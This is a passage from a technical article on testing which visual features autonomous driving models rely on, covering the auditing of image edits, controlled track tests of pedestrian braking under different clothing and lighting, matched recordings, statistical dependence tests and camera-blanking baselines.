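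In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the blending step raised the similarity of the background to the true one from 28.8 to 35.5 decibels, reducing the squared pixel error by almost 80%. But if the network fails to recognise part of a shadow, the blending restores that part. The network was also trained on images of 512 by 512 pixels, much smaller than many driving cameras produce, so a tester should check small or distant objects with particular care.

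None of the four rating questions covered consistency over time. ObjectClear fills each frame separately, so the kerb behind a removed van may look slightly different from one frame to the next, and a driving model that takes several frames could respond to the flicker. The omission may have lowered the ratings of DiffuEraser, the video tool, because its main purpose is to keep frames consistent.

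A few edits can be bad even when the average is high, so Manalu and colleagues checked the results again before using them. They discarded pairs in which the object was still visible, traces such as tail-light glare remained, or the rebuilt background had a substantial flaw.

The rule is sensible, but it probably removes more wet night scenes than dry daytime ones, because cars on wet roads at night are more likely to leave glare. Manalu and colleagues do not report how many pairs they discarded. A tester should report this number and the kinds of scene affected, because the result may not apply to those kinds of scene.

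### What the models did without the object

The removed object no longer appeared in the models' written reasoning as present or relevant. This suggests that the edits worked, at least judging by the models' descriptions, and that the reasoning depended on the camera images.

The planned path did not always change when the reasoning did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text gave a plan to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. After the truck was removed from the images, the text gave a plan to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

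The model may have continued a movement to the right that was already in its ego history, so the example doesn't show that the path never depended on the truck. It is better evidence that the new explanation did not describe the new path. The team inspected all the outputs by hand but reports neither the number of such mismatches nor the average path deviation after a removal. The study therefore shows that mismatches occur, but not how common they are.

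The edit may not have caused the mismatch, because the Alpamayo models' text and paths often disagreed on unedited recordings too. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described going left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1 and 66 of 74 for AutoVLA. This measure may miss some matches when a model plans a small nudge, because on a right-hand bend the path can end to the right even if the car moves left within its lane. However, AutoVLA's much better result suggests that bends are unlikely to explain all of the mismatches.

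### Changing the reasoning instead of the image

Manalu and colleagues also did the reverse test. They kept the images the same, edited the model's written reasoning, and had the model plan a path from the edited text. Some edits reversed the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler.

Any change of wording might move the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The team therefore also tried a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

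effect of meaning = path deviation after the edit − path deviation after the paraphrase

For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 m more than the paraphrase did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras. On the same recordings, deleting AutoVLA's reasoning had an effect of 0.67 m, compared with 0.26 m for rewriting the decision. For a fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

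The study has no control for its image edits equivalent to the paraphrase. When a path changed after the team removed a truck, the editing itself could have caused some of the change, so it is important to check each edit carefully.

### Auditing an edit

At the 2026 XAI4CV workshop on explainable computer vision, Tang and Law presented a protocol for auditing edits of street photographs. Its main principle is that an edit is not evidence just because it changed a model's score. The edit has to pass an audit first. Their checks translate into four questions for a driving test:

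- Did the edit succeed? A traffic light that should be green must be clearly green in every frame and camera.
- Is the change local? Nothing should differ outside the object and its effects, including other signals, brake lights and road markings.
- Is it realistic? The lighting, perspective and sharpness should match the rest of the image.
- Is it still the same place? The junction, the lanes and the camera's viewpoint should not have changed.

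*VETO* (2026), a study of how to protect photographs from AI editing, defines a successful edit similarly and also requires people and objects to keep their identity unless the instruction says otherwise. In a test of brake lights, for example, the edit should turn off the lights of the car ahead without changing it into a different model of car.

In their full paper, Tang and Law proposed 250 edits in 50 street scenes and allowed up to five attempts at each, but only 177 passed. Among the 73 that failed, 45 had no visible change where there should have been one, 25 had changes beyond the target, and five looked unrealistic. In one case, the editor should have repainted a worn crosswalk but added a new one in the foreground instead.

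Edits that change nothing are easy to overlook because the image looks natural, and they make a model seem less dependent on a feature than it is. If those 45 failures had stayed in the set of 250 and the other 205 edits had each moved a planned path by 1 m, the average path deviation would have been 0.82 m instead of 1 m.

Tang and Law ran the audit before interpreting any scores, and anyone testing a driving model should do the same. A tester who already knows that the path did not move may look harder for a flaw in the edit and reject more of those pairs, and the remaining pairs will then exaggerate the effect.

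One part of their audit is too lenient for testing a driving model. They told the model that checked the edits to accept small shifts in colour tone and changes in texture unless these altered the meaning of the scene. That is reasonable for a study of how safe a street looks to people, but nobody knows in advance whether such changes will affect a driving model's output.

### Measuring what changed outside the target

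Text-instructed editors often change things that the instruction didn't mention. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) tested five editors on replacing a marked piece of text in 200 images. Depending on the editor, between 3.5% and 11.5% of the pixels outside the marked area changed noticeably. When one editor changed the name on a shop sign, it also changed the name on a distant menu. Similarly, an editor instructed to change one of several matching traffic lights might change the others too. Most of the images were screenshots, receipts and documents, so the percentages may differ for street scenes.

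Training an editor to leave the rest of the image alone helps only a little. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, rewarded an editor for carrying out the instruction and penalised it for unrequested changes. They measured the remaining changes as follows:

off-target change = total pixel difference outside the target ÷ number of pixels outside the target

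On 600 edits, this fell by 8.4%. The editor improved on most kinds of edit, but on a separate benchmark its automated quality score for removing objects fell from 5.85 to 5.62 out of 10. For moving objects, the score rose from 2.51 to 4.09, which is still low. A tester who wants to move a stop line closer would do better to use a simulator.

Pixel measurements can miss the changes that matter most to a driving model. Suppose an edit accidentally changes a second traffic light in an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If its lamp is 10 pixels wide and each pixel changes by 150 levels out of 255, the average difference across the image is less than 0.01 levels. A harmless drift of one level everywhere would give an average about 175 times as large. Li and Chu's method would also be poor at detecting a changed lamp, because it compares the images in shades of grey and ignores small regions. When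 testing a driving model, it makes sense to crop the images to each signal, sign, brake light and road marking and compare each one separately.

### A second model's reading

A second model can describe the differences in words. In Chen and colleagues' system, a vision-language model receives the original image, the instruction and the edited image. It lists the requested changes that are missing and the changes that nobody requested. Another model merges the lists for 16 versions of the same edit, and the vision-language model then checks each version against the merged list.

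Two people checked the results for 60 such groups. They agreed that 553 of the 565 listed problems were visible in the images, and found no obvious omission in 58 of the groups.

*EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, reported much less encouraging results. People examined 783 edits from an older editor and judged 77% of them accurate but unexpected in some way, and only 8% plainly accurate. They listed an average of six differences per edit, and the best vision-language models found just 12% of those differences.

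Newer models probably explain part of the gap between the two studies, but the tasks also differ. Chen and colleagues' system can detect a problem in any of 16 versions, and people then look for obvious omissions, which is easier than listing every difference. A tester with only one version of an edit shouldn't expect such a complete list.

It also helps to ask for comparisons instead of scores. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, found that models agree with people more often when they choose the better of two edits than when they rate each one separately. Their judging model, which compares how well two edits preserve the rest of the image, agreed with experts on about 82% of pairs. A tester could make several edits of a scene, have the judging model pick the best, and then inspect that one, because even the best edit may have a serious flaw.

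Making the same edit to many images can reveal unwanted changes that checking images one at a time would miss. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* edited one attribute of a face at a time and used CLIP, a network that scores how well text matches an image, to measure how much each of the other attributes changed. A tester could do the same for junctions by changing the traffic light in many scenes and measuring the average change in the number of cars, the visibility of the stop line and the brightness of the street. If the stop line regularly becomes clearer when the light is changed to red, the editing tool is adding a confound.

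### Traces that people miss

A driving model may respond to pixel patterns that human raters can't see. Nguyen and colleagues show how strong such patterns can be. They made several versions of each of 630 Nano-Banana edits, all with the same resampling and compression, and tested how well two detectors, TruFor and MVSS-Net, could distinguish each version from the original photograph. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect.

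| Version of the image | TruFor | MVSS-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana's complete output | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Its output, with the original content copied back over the edit | 82.4 | 98.5 |
| The original photograph, with only the edited area copied in | 71.9 | 92.1 |
| The original photograph, with the same area copied in from a reprocessed copy of itself | 49.0 | 50.7 |

The detectors recognised the editor's output more easily when the edit had been removed than when the edit was the only change. Most of what they had learned to detect was therefore spread across the whole image. The last row shows that the detectors did not recognise a copied area by the seam around it. Nano-Banana also adds an invisible watermark to its images, and the team could not determine whether the detectors were responding to the watermark, the regeneration of the image, or both.

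Nebioglu and colleagues found something similar for inpainting, in a set of images that included many street scenes. Two commercial detectors identified more than 90% of images correctly when the inpainting tool had rebuilt the whole picture. Their accuracy fell to about 55% when the team copied the original pixels back outside the mask. People's accuracy fell from 64% to 56%, so they were much less accurate than the detectors even when the editing traces were strong.

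These results do not show that driving models respond to the same traces. The detectors were trained to detect them, whereas a driving model is trained to plan a path, a task the traces would not help with. But its training recordings probably contained few edited images, so it had little chance to become insensitive to the traces and could still respond to them.

Copying the original pixels back outside the edit removes much of the risk. A tester can also compress and rebuild the original image in the same way as the edited one, so that both carry similar traces. Neither method removes the traces in the filled area itself. In the third row of the table, the detectors found the edited area more often than chance even though the rest of the photograph was untouched. If a tester removes a truck, one image has generated road where the other has real pixels of a truck. A change in the planned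 path could come from the truck's absence or from the generated pixels.

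## Making the pair in the real world with staged runs and matched recordings

A tester can also change the real object. If a dummy on a test track wears a different jacket, every sensor on the car records the real jacket, without the traces an editing tool leaves in a recording. But no two runs are identical, because the car arrives at a slightly different speed each time and the daylight shifts. A staged test therefore compares two series of runs instead of two copies of one input, and much of the work goes into keeping the series otherwise alike.

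### Keeping the runs alike

The track tests described here evaluate automatic emergency braking, a system that brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. It is simpler than a driving model, but the same method works for both.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, shows the usual controls. A robotic platform carries an adult dummy across the road at 5 km/h while a car approaches at 40 km/h. The team times the run so that the middle of the car's front bumper hits the dummy if the car does not slow down. During the last five seconds, the car's speed must stay within 1.6 km/h of the target and its position within 0.3 m of the lane centre. The dummy must stay within 0.1 m of its path. The team repeats any run that exceeds one of these limits.

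Even within these limits, stopping distances can differ by 1 m. A car braking at 1 g needs 5.8 m to stop from 38.4 km/h and 6.8 m from 41.6 km/h. In four of its night runs, a Tesla Model 3 missed the dummy by only 0.26 to 0.46 m, so a permitted difference in speed could have turned a miss into a hit. It therefore helps to record when and how hard the car braked, as well as whether it hit the dummy.

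The order of the runs matters too. In both daylight and darkness, AAA finished the runs with ordinary clothing before changing the dummy into high-visibility clothing. Anything that drifted in the meantime, such as brake temperature or the height of the sun, changed along with the clothing. A tester can avoid this by alternating the outfits, or check for it by returning to the first outfit at the end.

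### The clothing study

In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a study of pedestrian clothing titled *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). Kidd and Spivey tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three use forward-facing cameras, and two also have radar. Each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark toward an adult dummy on a crosswalk.

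Kidd and Spivey varied three things:

- **Clothing:** black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with 3 cm reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes.
- **Street lighting:** none, 10 lux or 20 lux. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.
- **Direction:** the dummy crossed from the near side or the far side of the road.

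They tested all 24 combinations with low-beam headlamps. They also tested the black clothes with high beams and no street lighting in each direction, which made 26 conditions. Each car had up to three runs per condition, but the team stopped early if the results were consistent, for example if the car barely slowed in two runs in a row. They did 167 runs in total.

| Car | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Average reduction in speed |
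|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

These figures combine all the outfits and light levels, so they show how the cars differ but not the effect of clothing. The collision rate is also a coarse measure, since the Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda but lost nearly twice as much speed before impact.

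To find the effect of clothing, one has to compare outfits for the same car at the same light level. These are the Mazda's average reductions in speed with low beams:

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With white clothes, the reduction averaged 34% and hardly changed with the lighting.

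Adding the jacket improved the Mazda's braking by 23 percentage points with no street lighting and by 27 at 10 lux, but worsened it by 22 at 20 lux. The average improvement of about 9 points is not close to the effect at any of the three levels. Each figure in the table comes from six runs at most, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The strips had the clearest effect. Neither the Mazda nor the Honda ever slowed for a dummy wearing them. The Subaru failed to stop in time only once, for a dummy wearing the strips. For the Honda, only the runs with street lighting can show an effect of the strips, because without lighting it did not slow for the plain black clothes either.

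Within each comparison, the car, its speed, the dummy, the crossing and the lighting stayed the same. But the strips affected several visual features at once. They made parts of the dummy much brighter, increased the contrast with the black clothes and changed the visible outline. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate segments instead of a complete human form.

The white clothes are a partial check on this, because they make the dummy brighter without breaking up its outline. The Honda slowed for the dummy in white when the street lighting was on, so extra brightness alone is probably not the problem. However, reflective material sends headlamp light straight back towards the car and looks far brighter than white cloth. Two more outfits would help separate the explanations. One would have ordinary white tape in place of the reflective strips, which would keep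 the pattern without the strong reflection. The other would be a fully reflective suit, which would have no pattern.

Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard test dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the dummies in IIHS's standard tests wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night tests.

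### A second test of high-visibility clothing

Kidd and Spivey left open whether reflective strips cause the same trouble on brightly coloured work clothes. AAA's test bears on this question. Its dummy wore either standard clothing or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the kind that road workers wear. Each of four cars made five runs in each outfit, by day and by night. The table shows how many of the five night runs ended without a collision:

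| Car | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 13 |

The effects of clothing on different cars cancel out in the totals, which makes clothing seem hardly to matter. The Accord braked in three of five runs with standard clothing but in none with high-visibility clothing. The Malibu did better with high-visibility clothing.

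In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs, so the colour and cut of the work clothes are not enough to make its system fail. The system failed only in the dark, when the headlamps lit the reflective material. This fits the idea that strong reflections are part of the cause, although darkness also hides the rest of the figure.

A count of collisions can mislead because it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a full emergency stop. In the Tesla's daytime runs with the dummy in standard clothing, emergency braking never activated, yet the car did not hit the dummy in three of the five runs. AAA credits regenerative braking, which slowed the car at up to 0.2 g once the driver responded to the warning by releasing the accelerator. At that rate, a car needs about 31 m to stop from 40 km/h, but the earliest warning came 27 m from the dummy, so the car was probably still moving when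 the dummy walked clear of it.

### The painted wall

Public demonstrations often lack such controls. In a YouTube video from March 2025, the engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla at a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla drove through the wall, while a second car equipped with lidar stopped.

Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving software. They also pointed to footage in which Autopilot appeared to switch off shortly before the impact. If it did, viewers can't tell from the video which system should have stopped the car, or whether something the driver did had overridden it. Recording the software version, the active mode and the pedal inputs would have resolved most of these questions. AAA, for example, used a sensor on the brake pedal to confirm that the driver had not braked.

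The video also lacked a run at a plain wall. If the same car in the same mode had stopped for an unpainted wall, the painting would be the likely cause of the crash, but if it had hit that wall too, the painting might have made no difference. The lidar car cannot serve as this control because its hardware and software were different. The video shows that the Tesla failed to stop for this wall on this occasion, but it is weak evidence that the picture fooled the car.

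### Varied conditions in Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, bases its tests on a nearly empty scene. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires a dry track, no rain or snow, and more than 2,000 lux of even light for daytime tests. The surroundings must be plain, with nothing shaped like the target. These conditions make the results repeatable, but a manufacturer can tune a car to them. Since January 2026, the tests have therefore included "robustness layers", specified changes to the standard scenarios.

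One group of layers mostly changes how the target moves, such as its speed, starting position or heading. For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly selects one of the layers in this group where the manufacturer has predicted good performance. The laboratory runs the standard tests with that layer. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory repeats the test without the layer.

The protocol thus varies one factor at a time on the track, but it produces a matched pair only after a car fails with the layer. If the car passes, it doesn't need a run without the layer, so the test doesn't show whether the layer affected its braking. That is reasonable for a rating, which only has to establish whether the car performs well enough.

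The other group of layers is closer to single-feature testing. It covers the target's type and appearance, bad weather, darkness, glare, roadside clutter and obstructed views. Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' data from real driving for these layers and does not routinely test them on the track, though it can request track tests of some, such as clutter and headlamp glare. The protocol provides no track test for appearance, which includes clothing.

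Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that Euro NCAP is introducing the changes in steps to keep the tests repeatable and affordable. The layers account for about 10% of the score in frontal-collision tests. In early trials, the researchers also dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket and in a dark dress. They found that minor additions, such as traffic cones along the car's path, could greatly weaken the braking of cars that did well without them. They see limited value for consumers in knowing which part of a system caused a failure, but an engineer who has to fix the system needs that information.

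Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the exact layouts. Many of them add a single object to a standard scenario, such as a parked SUV, a litter bin or a post. The posts stand 1.0 to 1.5 m from the pedestrian's path and are 7, 12 or 23 cm thick, so a laboratory could use them to study the effect of thickness.

Other layouts change more than one thing at once. In one night test, a stopped car with its headlamps on faces the test car. Comparing this with the standard night test measures the combined effect of the stopped car and its glare. To isolate the glare, the laboratory would need another run with the same car in place and its headlamps off.

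Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues object in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* that one layer per scenario cannot cover all the important mechanisms behind real crashes. They are right if the aim is to predict how safe a car will be on the road, but single changes are easier to interpret when you are looking for a cause.

### Stripes and stereo depth

Changing an object's texture can also change a car's estimate of its distance. Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side and measuring how far it shifts between them. On a surface with identical stripes, many points look alike, so the software can match the wrong ones.

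In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that simple repeating patterns can greatly change the estimated distance to a real obstacle. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the obstacle could appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was. Conventional algorithms and neural networks had similar weaknesses. In a real-world driving test, half a second of exposure to a pattern triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving system.

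The team studied deliberate attacks, but the same error can happen by accident. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) gives the stripes on a fence as an example.

The finding shows that texture alone can change the estimated depth of an object that hasn't moved. If a model that uses stereo depth brakes harder for a striped panel than for a plain one, it may have learned to respond to stripes, or it may be responding sensibly to a wrong distance estimate. A tester can tell which by recording the estimated distance in both runs. The 20 m and 12 m figures are extremes, not typical errors, and they don't apply to single-camera models.

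### Matching recordings of the same place

Staged runs are slow and cover few places. Test fleets often drive the same streets many times, so a tester can instead look for two recordings of one place that differ mainly in the feature of interest. For a traffic light, the procedure could be:

1. Choose a junction with many recordings.
2. From each recording, take the frames in which the car is in the same lane and at the same distance from the stop line.
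3. Keep the recordings with similar weather, time of day and speed, and no car close ahead.
4. Pair each red-light recording with the most similar green-light one.
5. Run the model on both and compare its plans.
6. Do the same with pairs in which both lights are green, to measure how much the plans differ for other reasons.

Matched recordings use only real images, but requiring a close match quickly reduces the number available. Suppose a fleet has passed a junction 1,000 times, half of them with a red light. If 70% of those 500 recordings are in dry weather, 20% fall within the chosen two-hour window, 30% have no car close ahead and 40% are at a similar speed, only about eight remain (500 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4), assuming these conditions are unrelated.

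Matching also controls only for what the tester has measured. Parked cars, pedestrians on the pavement, leaves on the trees and the car's exact position in its lane can still differ. Choosing recordings made a few minutes apart reduces many of these differences, but other traffic and the crossing signals will have changed.

The car's own speed is harder to match because drivers slow down for red lights. If the tester keeps only the red-light recordings in which the car is still at full speed, many of them may show a light that has just changed or a driver who has not noticed it, so the result may not apply to ordinary approaches. As with edited scenes, choosing frames from farther away reduces this problem.

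### Testing for a remaining association

When there are too few close matches, a statistical test can use all the recordings. Reimers and colleagues developed one such method, and Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, applied it to image classifiers in 2023. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is:

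X ⊥ Ŷ | Y

Here *X* is the feature, *Ŷ* is the model's output and *Y* is the correct label. The formula means that, among images with the same correct label, the output is statistically independent of the feature. Any model that brakes correctly will brake more often at red lights, so the test compares only frames with the same correct action. If the output still varies with the feature, the conclusion is that the model uses information contained in that feature.

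Penzel and colleagues tested two models that classify cauliflowers in drone photographs as ready to harvest or not. Both appeared to use the size of the head, which is what farmers look at, and neither appeared to use the amount of weeds. As a check, the team ran the same tests on a network that had not been trained on cauliflowers, and it used none of the eight features tested.

Both cauliflower models also appeared to use image brightness, and one appeared to use the recording date. But brightness and date were associated, probably because the weather differed from day to day, so a model that used only one could seem to use both. Penzel and colleagues note that no test of this kind is reliable for every type of data, so they used three. They also point out that a positive result does not establish how the output would change if someone changed the feature.

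Driving adds a further problem, which the invented set of 1,000 junction frames illustrates. The model there brakes at 3 m/s² for stopped cars and ignores the lights, although braking is correct in all 550 frames with a red light or a stopped car:

| Light, in frames where braking is correct | Frames | Frames with a stopped car | Average planned braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 500 | 450 | 2.7 m/s² |
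| Green | 50 | 50 | 3.0 m/s² |

The braking still varies with the light, so with enough frames the test would wrongly indicate that the model uses the light, even though changing it would not affect this model's braking. The association is a case of collider bias, caused by selecting frames by their correct label. In this example, braking is correct at a green light only if there is a stopped car, but it can be correct at a red light without one. Comparing only frames with a stopped car removes the bias, giving an average of 3.0 m/s² for both colours, but the tester has to know that stopped cars are the rival cue.

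The test can also miss a real dependence. If a model gives only yes-or-no answers and is always right, it gives the same answer for every frame with the same correct label, so no association with the feature can remain, even if the model depends on it. The method therefore works better with a graded output, such as planned braking, and on recordings where the model makes some mistakes.

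## Checking first that the test can register what the camera sees

Suppose a tester erases the stop line from 200 junction scenes, and the model's planned paths end up an average of 1 cm further from the paths the human drivers took. Before concluding that the model ignores stop lines, the tester needs to know how much blanking every camera increases that distance. If it adds only 2 cm, the measure barely responds to anything the cameras see, and the 1 cm is very weak evidence of whether the model uses stop lines.

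The tester should therefore take away the whole image before testing any single feature:

1. Use the same scenes, the same output and the same measure as in the planned test.
2. Replace every frame from every camera with plain grey or black. Leave the ego history, the route and any text as they were.
3. Run the model on both versions and measure the response.
4. If the response is small, find out why before going further. If it is large, keep it as a yardstick.

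The yardstick puts the effect of a single feature on a scale:

relative effect = response to the single-feature edit ÷ response to the blanked cameras

If erasing a stop line moves the planned path by 0.3 m and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 m, the relative effect is 10%. Manalu and colleagues scaled the effects of their edits this way, and blanking moved their four models' plans by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average.

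A blanked model's output may seem sensible, so looking at the output alone is not enough. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), Gangisetty found that vision-language models asked for driving advice without an image sometimes refused and sometimes made confident recommendations.

The check can also expose a model that seems robust only because it makes little use of its cameras. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's "visual reliance" as the number of points it loses on NAVSIM when every image turns grey. A version of the VLA model NoRD, trained only by imitation, lost 0.3 points on average to motion blur, heavy compression and noise. But it lost only 18.6 points with grey images, whereas two other models, DriveBase and AutoVLA, lost between 43.3 and 49.6. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good driving, NoRD's visual reliance rose by 17.7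 points and its losses from degraded images rose slightly.

### How far ego history predicts the recorded path

The check became important in 2023, when researchers found that a driving model could do well on a standard test without camera images. The test uses nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving, and measures how far a planned path lies from the one the human driver took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no images. It performed about as well as camera-based planners, and its average path error was about 20% lower.

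Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, made the test stricter by removing the past path as well. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's current speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two published camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that simply continues straight ahead at the current speed. The path error below is the average distance from the human path after one, two and three seconds:

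| Planner | Path error | Plans that hit another road user | Plans that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

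This is partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where the car's current motion is usually a good guide to the next three seconds.

Ego-MLP does well on this test without cameras, but this doesn't show that VAD makes no use of its camera images. To check, Li and colleagues gave the trained VAD model blank images. Its object detection failed completely, yet its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. They describe its planning as "largely unaffected", which is fair for the path error, but kerb hits rose by half, from 2.47% to 3.71%, and collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Kerb hits would be a better measure than path error for studying how the model uses road edges.

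VAD was far more sensitive to its speed input than to its camera image. When the team halved the speed value, the path error rose to 3.19 m. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the team blanked the image but falsified the speed. A fairer test would compare a false speed with a false image, or a missing speed with a blank image.

Using the car's own motion is not a fault in itself. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that using this information lowered the scores of two planners trained by imitation in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving, from 61.25 to 54.76 and from 54.90 to 53.64. But it raised the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning from 78.79 to 90.38, possibly because practice in a simulator, unlike imitation, exposes a planner to the consequences of carrying on as before.

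### Steering by the target point

A model can also use the route instead of the camera. Many models in CARLA receive target points, which are positions in the centre of the lane, on average about 30 m apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained two versions of TransFuser, a planner that uses a camera and lidar. One received the next target point, and the other received only a command such as "turn right". They trained each version three times and tested every copy three times on 16 routes in towns not used in training.

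With target points, the model completed 84% of the route on average and never strayed far from it. With commands, it completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre. To see why, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then bent towards the nearest target point. This brought the car back to the lane centre if the point was close, but if the point lay beyond a bend, the model could cut the corner and drive into the opposing lane. In one such case, TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate, so the network had the information it needed to follow the road but did not use it properly.

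The completion rates come from separately trained models, so they show how useful target points are, not how much a single trained model depends on them. The forced departures come closer to testing dependence, but the paper presents them as examples and does not count them. The team also replaced the step that averages the network's features over the whole scene with one that preserves their positions. Route completion rose to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, which supports the team's view that averaging had made it harder for the model to use visual information.

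A target point in the lane centre can hide the effect of an edit. If a tester erases the lane markings, the model may stay in its lane by heading for the target point, even if it would need the markings when it had no target point. Blanking the cameras would reveal the problem, because the planned path would still hardly move sideways.

### A small loss in one test and a larger one in another

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (May 2026), He, Lu and colleagues applied the check in both open and closed loop. Their model, Impromptu-VLA, receives one front-camera image and a text prompt that gives the car's current motion and its history over the past three seconds. They damaged or removed the image in 15 ways without retraining the model.

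The open-loop test measured path error on nuScenes. The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP's staged near-collisions, with 30 runs of each scenario and a safety score on which higher is better. These are some of the results:

| Change to the image | Path error, open loop | Safety score, closed loop | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Replaced with random noise | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% |
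| Removed | 0.333 m (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% |
| Shrunk by 90%, then enlarged again | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0% |
| Half of the encoded image pieces dropped | 0.318 m (+2.3%) | 1.284 (−17.4%) | 79.0% |
| 90% of the encoded image pieces dropped | 0.329 m (+5.8%) | 1.456 (−6.4%) | 75.5% |
| Large blocks of pieces shuffled | 0.325 m (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% |

The 7.1% rise in path error is only 2.2 cm, and no other change raised it more. Even removing the entire image barely changes path error, so this measure would be useless for testing whether Impromptu-VLA depends on a single visual feature.

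The closed-loop score responds more, which He and colleagues take as a sign that interactive driving depends more on vision. But the scenes also differ, since NeuroNCAP puts an obstacle in the car's way, whereas most nuScenes recordings show uneventful driving. Either difference could explain the result, and the experiment does not separate them.

The high collision rate is a bigger problem. The model avoided a collision in only 23.4% of runs with its camera working and in 20.7% without an image. A model that usually crashes can't get much worse, so the small gap may reflect poor driving as much as weak dependence on the camera. The small gap also makes the effect of a single feature very hard to measure. If a feature accounted for a tenth of the effect of removing the image, the safety score would change by only about 0.02.

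Shuffling blocks of the encoded image raised the score by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the scrambled scene may have looked more complicated and made the model drive more cautiously. If so, the model did respond to the image, but a tester who looked only for lower scores would have missed the response because it happened to improve the score.

Chance may also have affected the scores. Dropping half of the image pieces lowered the score more than dropping 90% of them, which is hard to explain by lost information. The paper also gives no uncertainty ranges, so the 14.6% fall from removing the image is only moderate evidence that the test registers what the camera sees. The result for shrinking the image is more convincing because the score falls further as the image loses more detail, by 5.3%, 27.2% and 31.5%.

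Shrinking the image by 90% also lowered the score by more than twice as many points as removing it. A single edit can therefore have a larger effect than removing the image, which makes its relative effect greater than 100%. This could happen if a poor image misleads the model, but the model relies on its motion history when it has no image.

One scenario gives clearer evidence of dependence on the image than the averages do. A vehicle was stopped in the car's path, and Impromptu-VLA slowed down when it had the image but kept driving when it did not.

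### Path error and change in the model's own plan

Path error compares a plan with what a human driver did, so path deviation, which compares the model's own two plans, is the more direct measure of dependence. An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. The distances are how far the car travels in three seconds:

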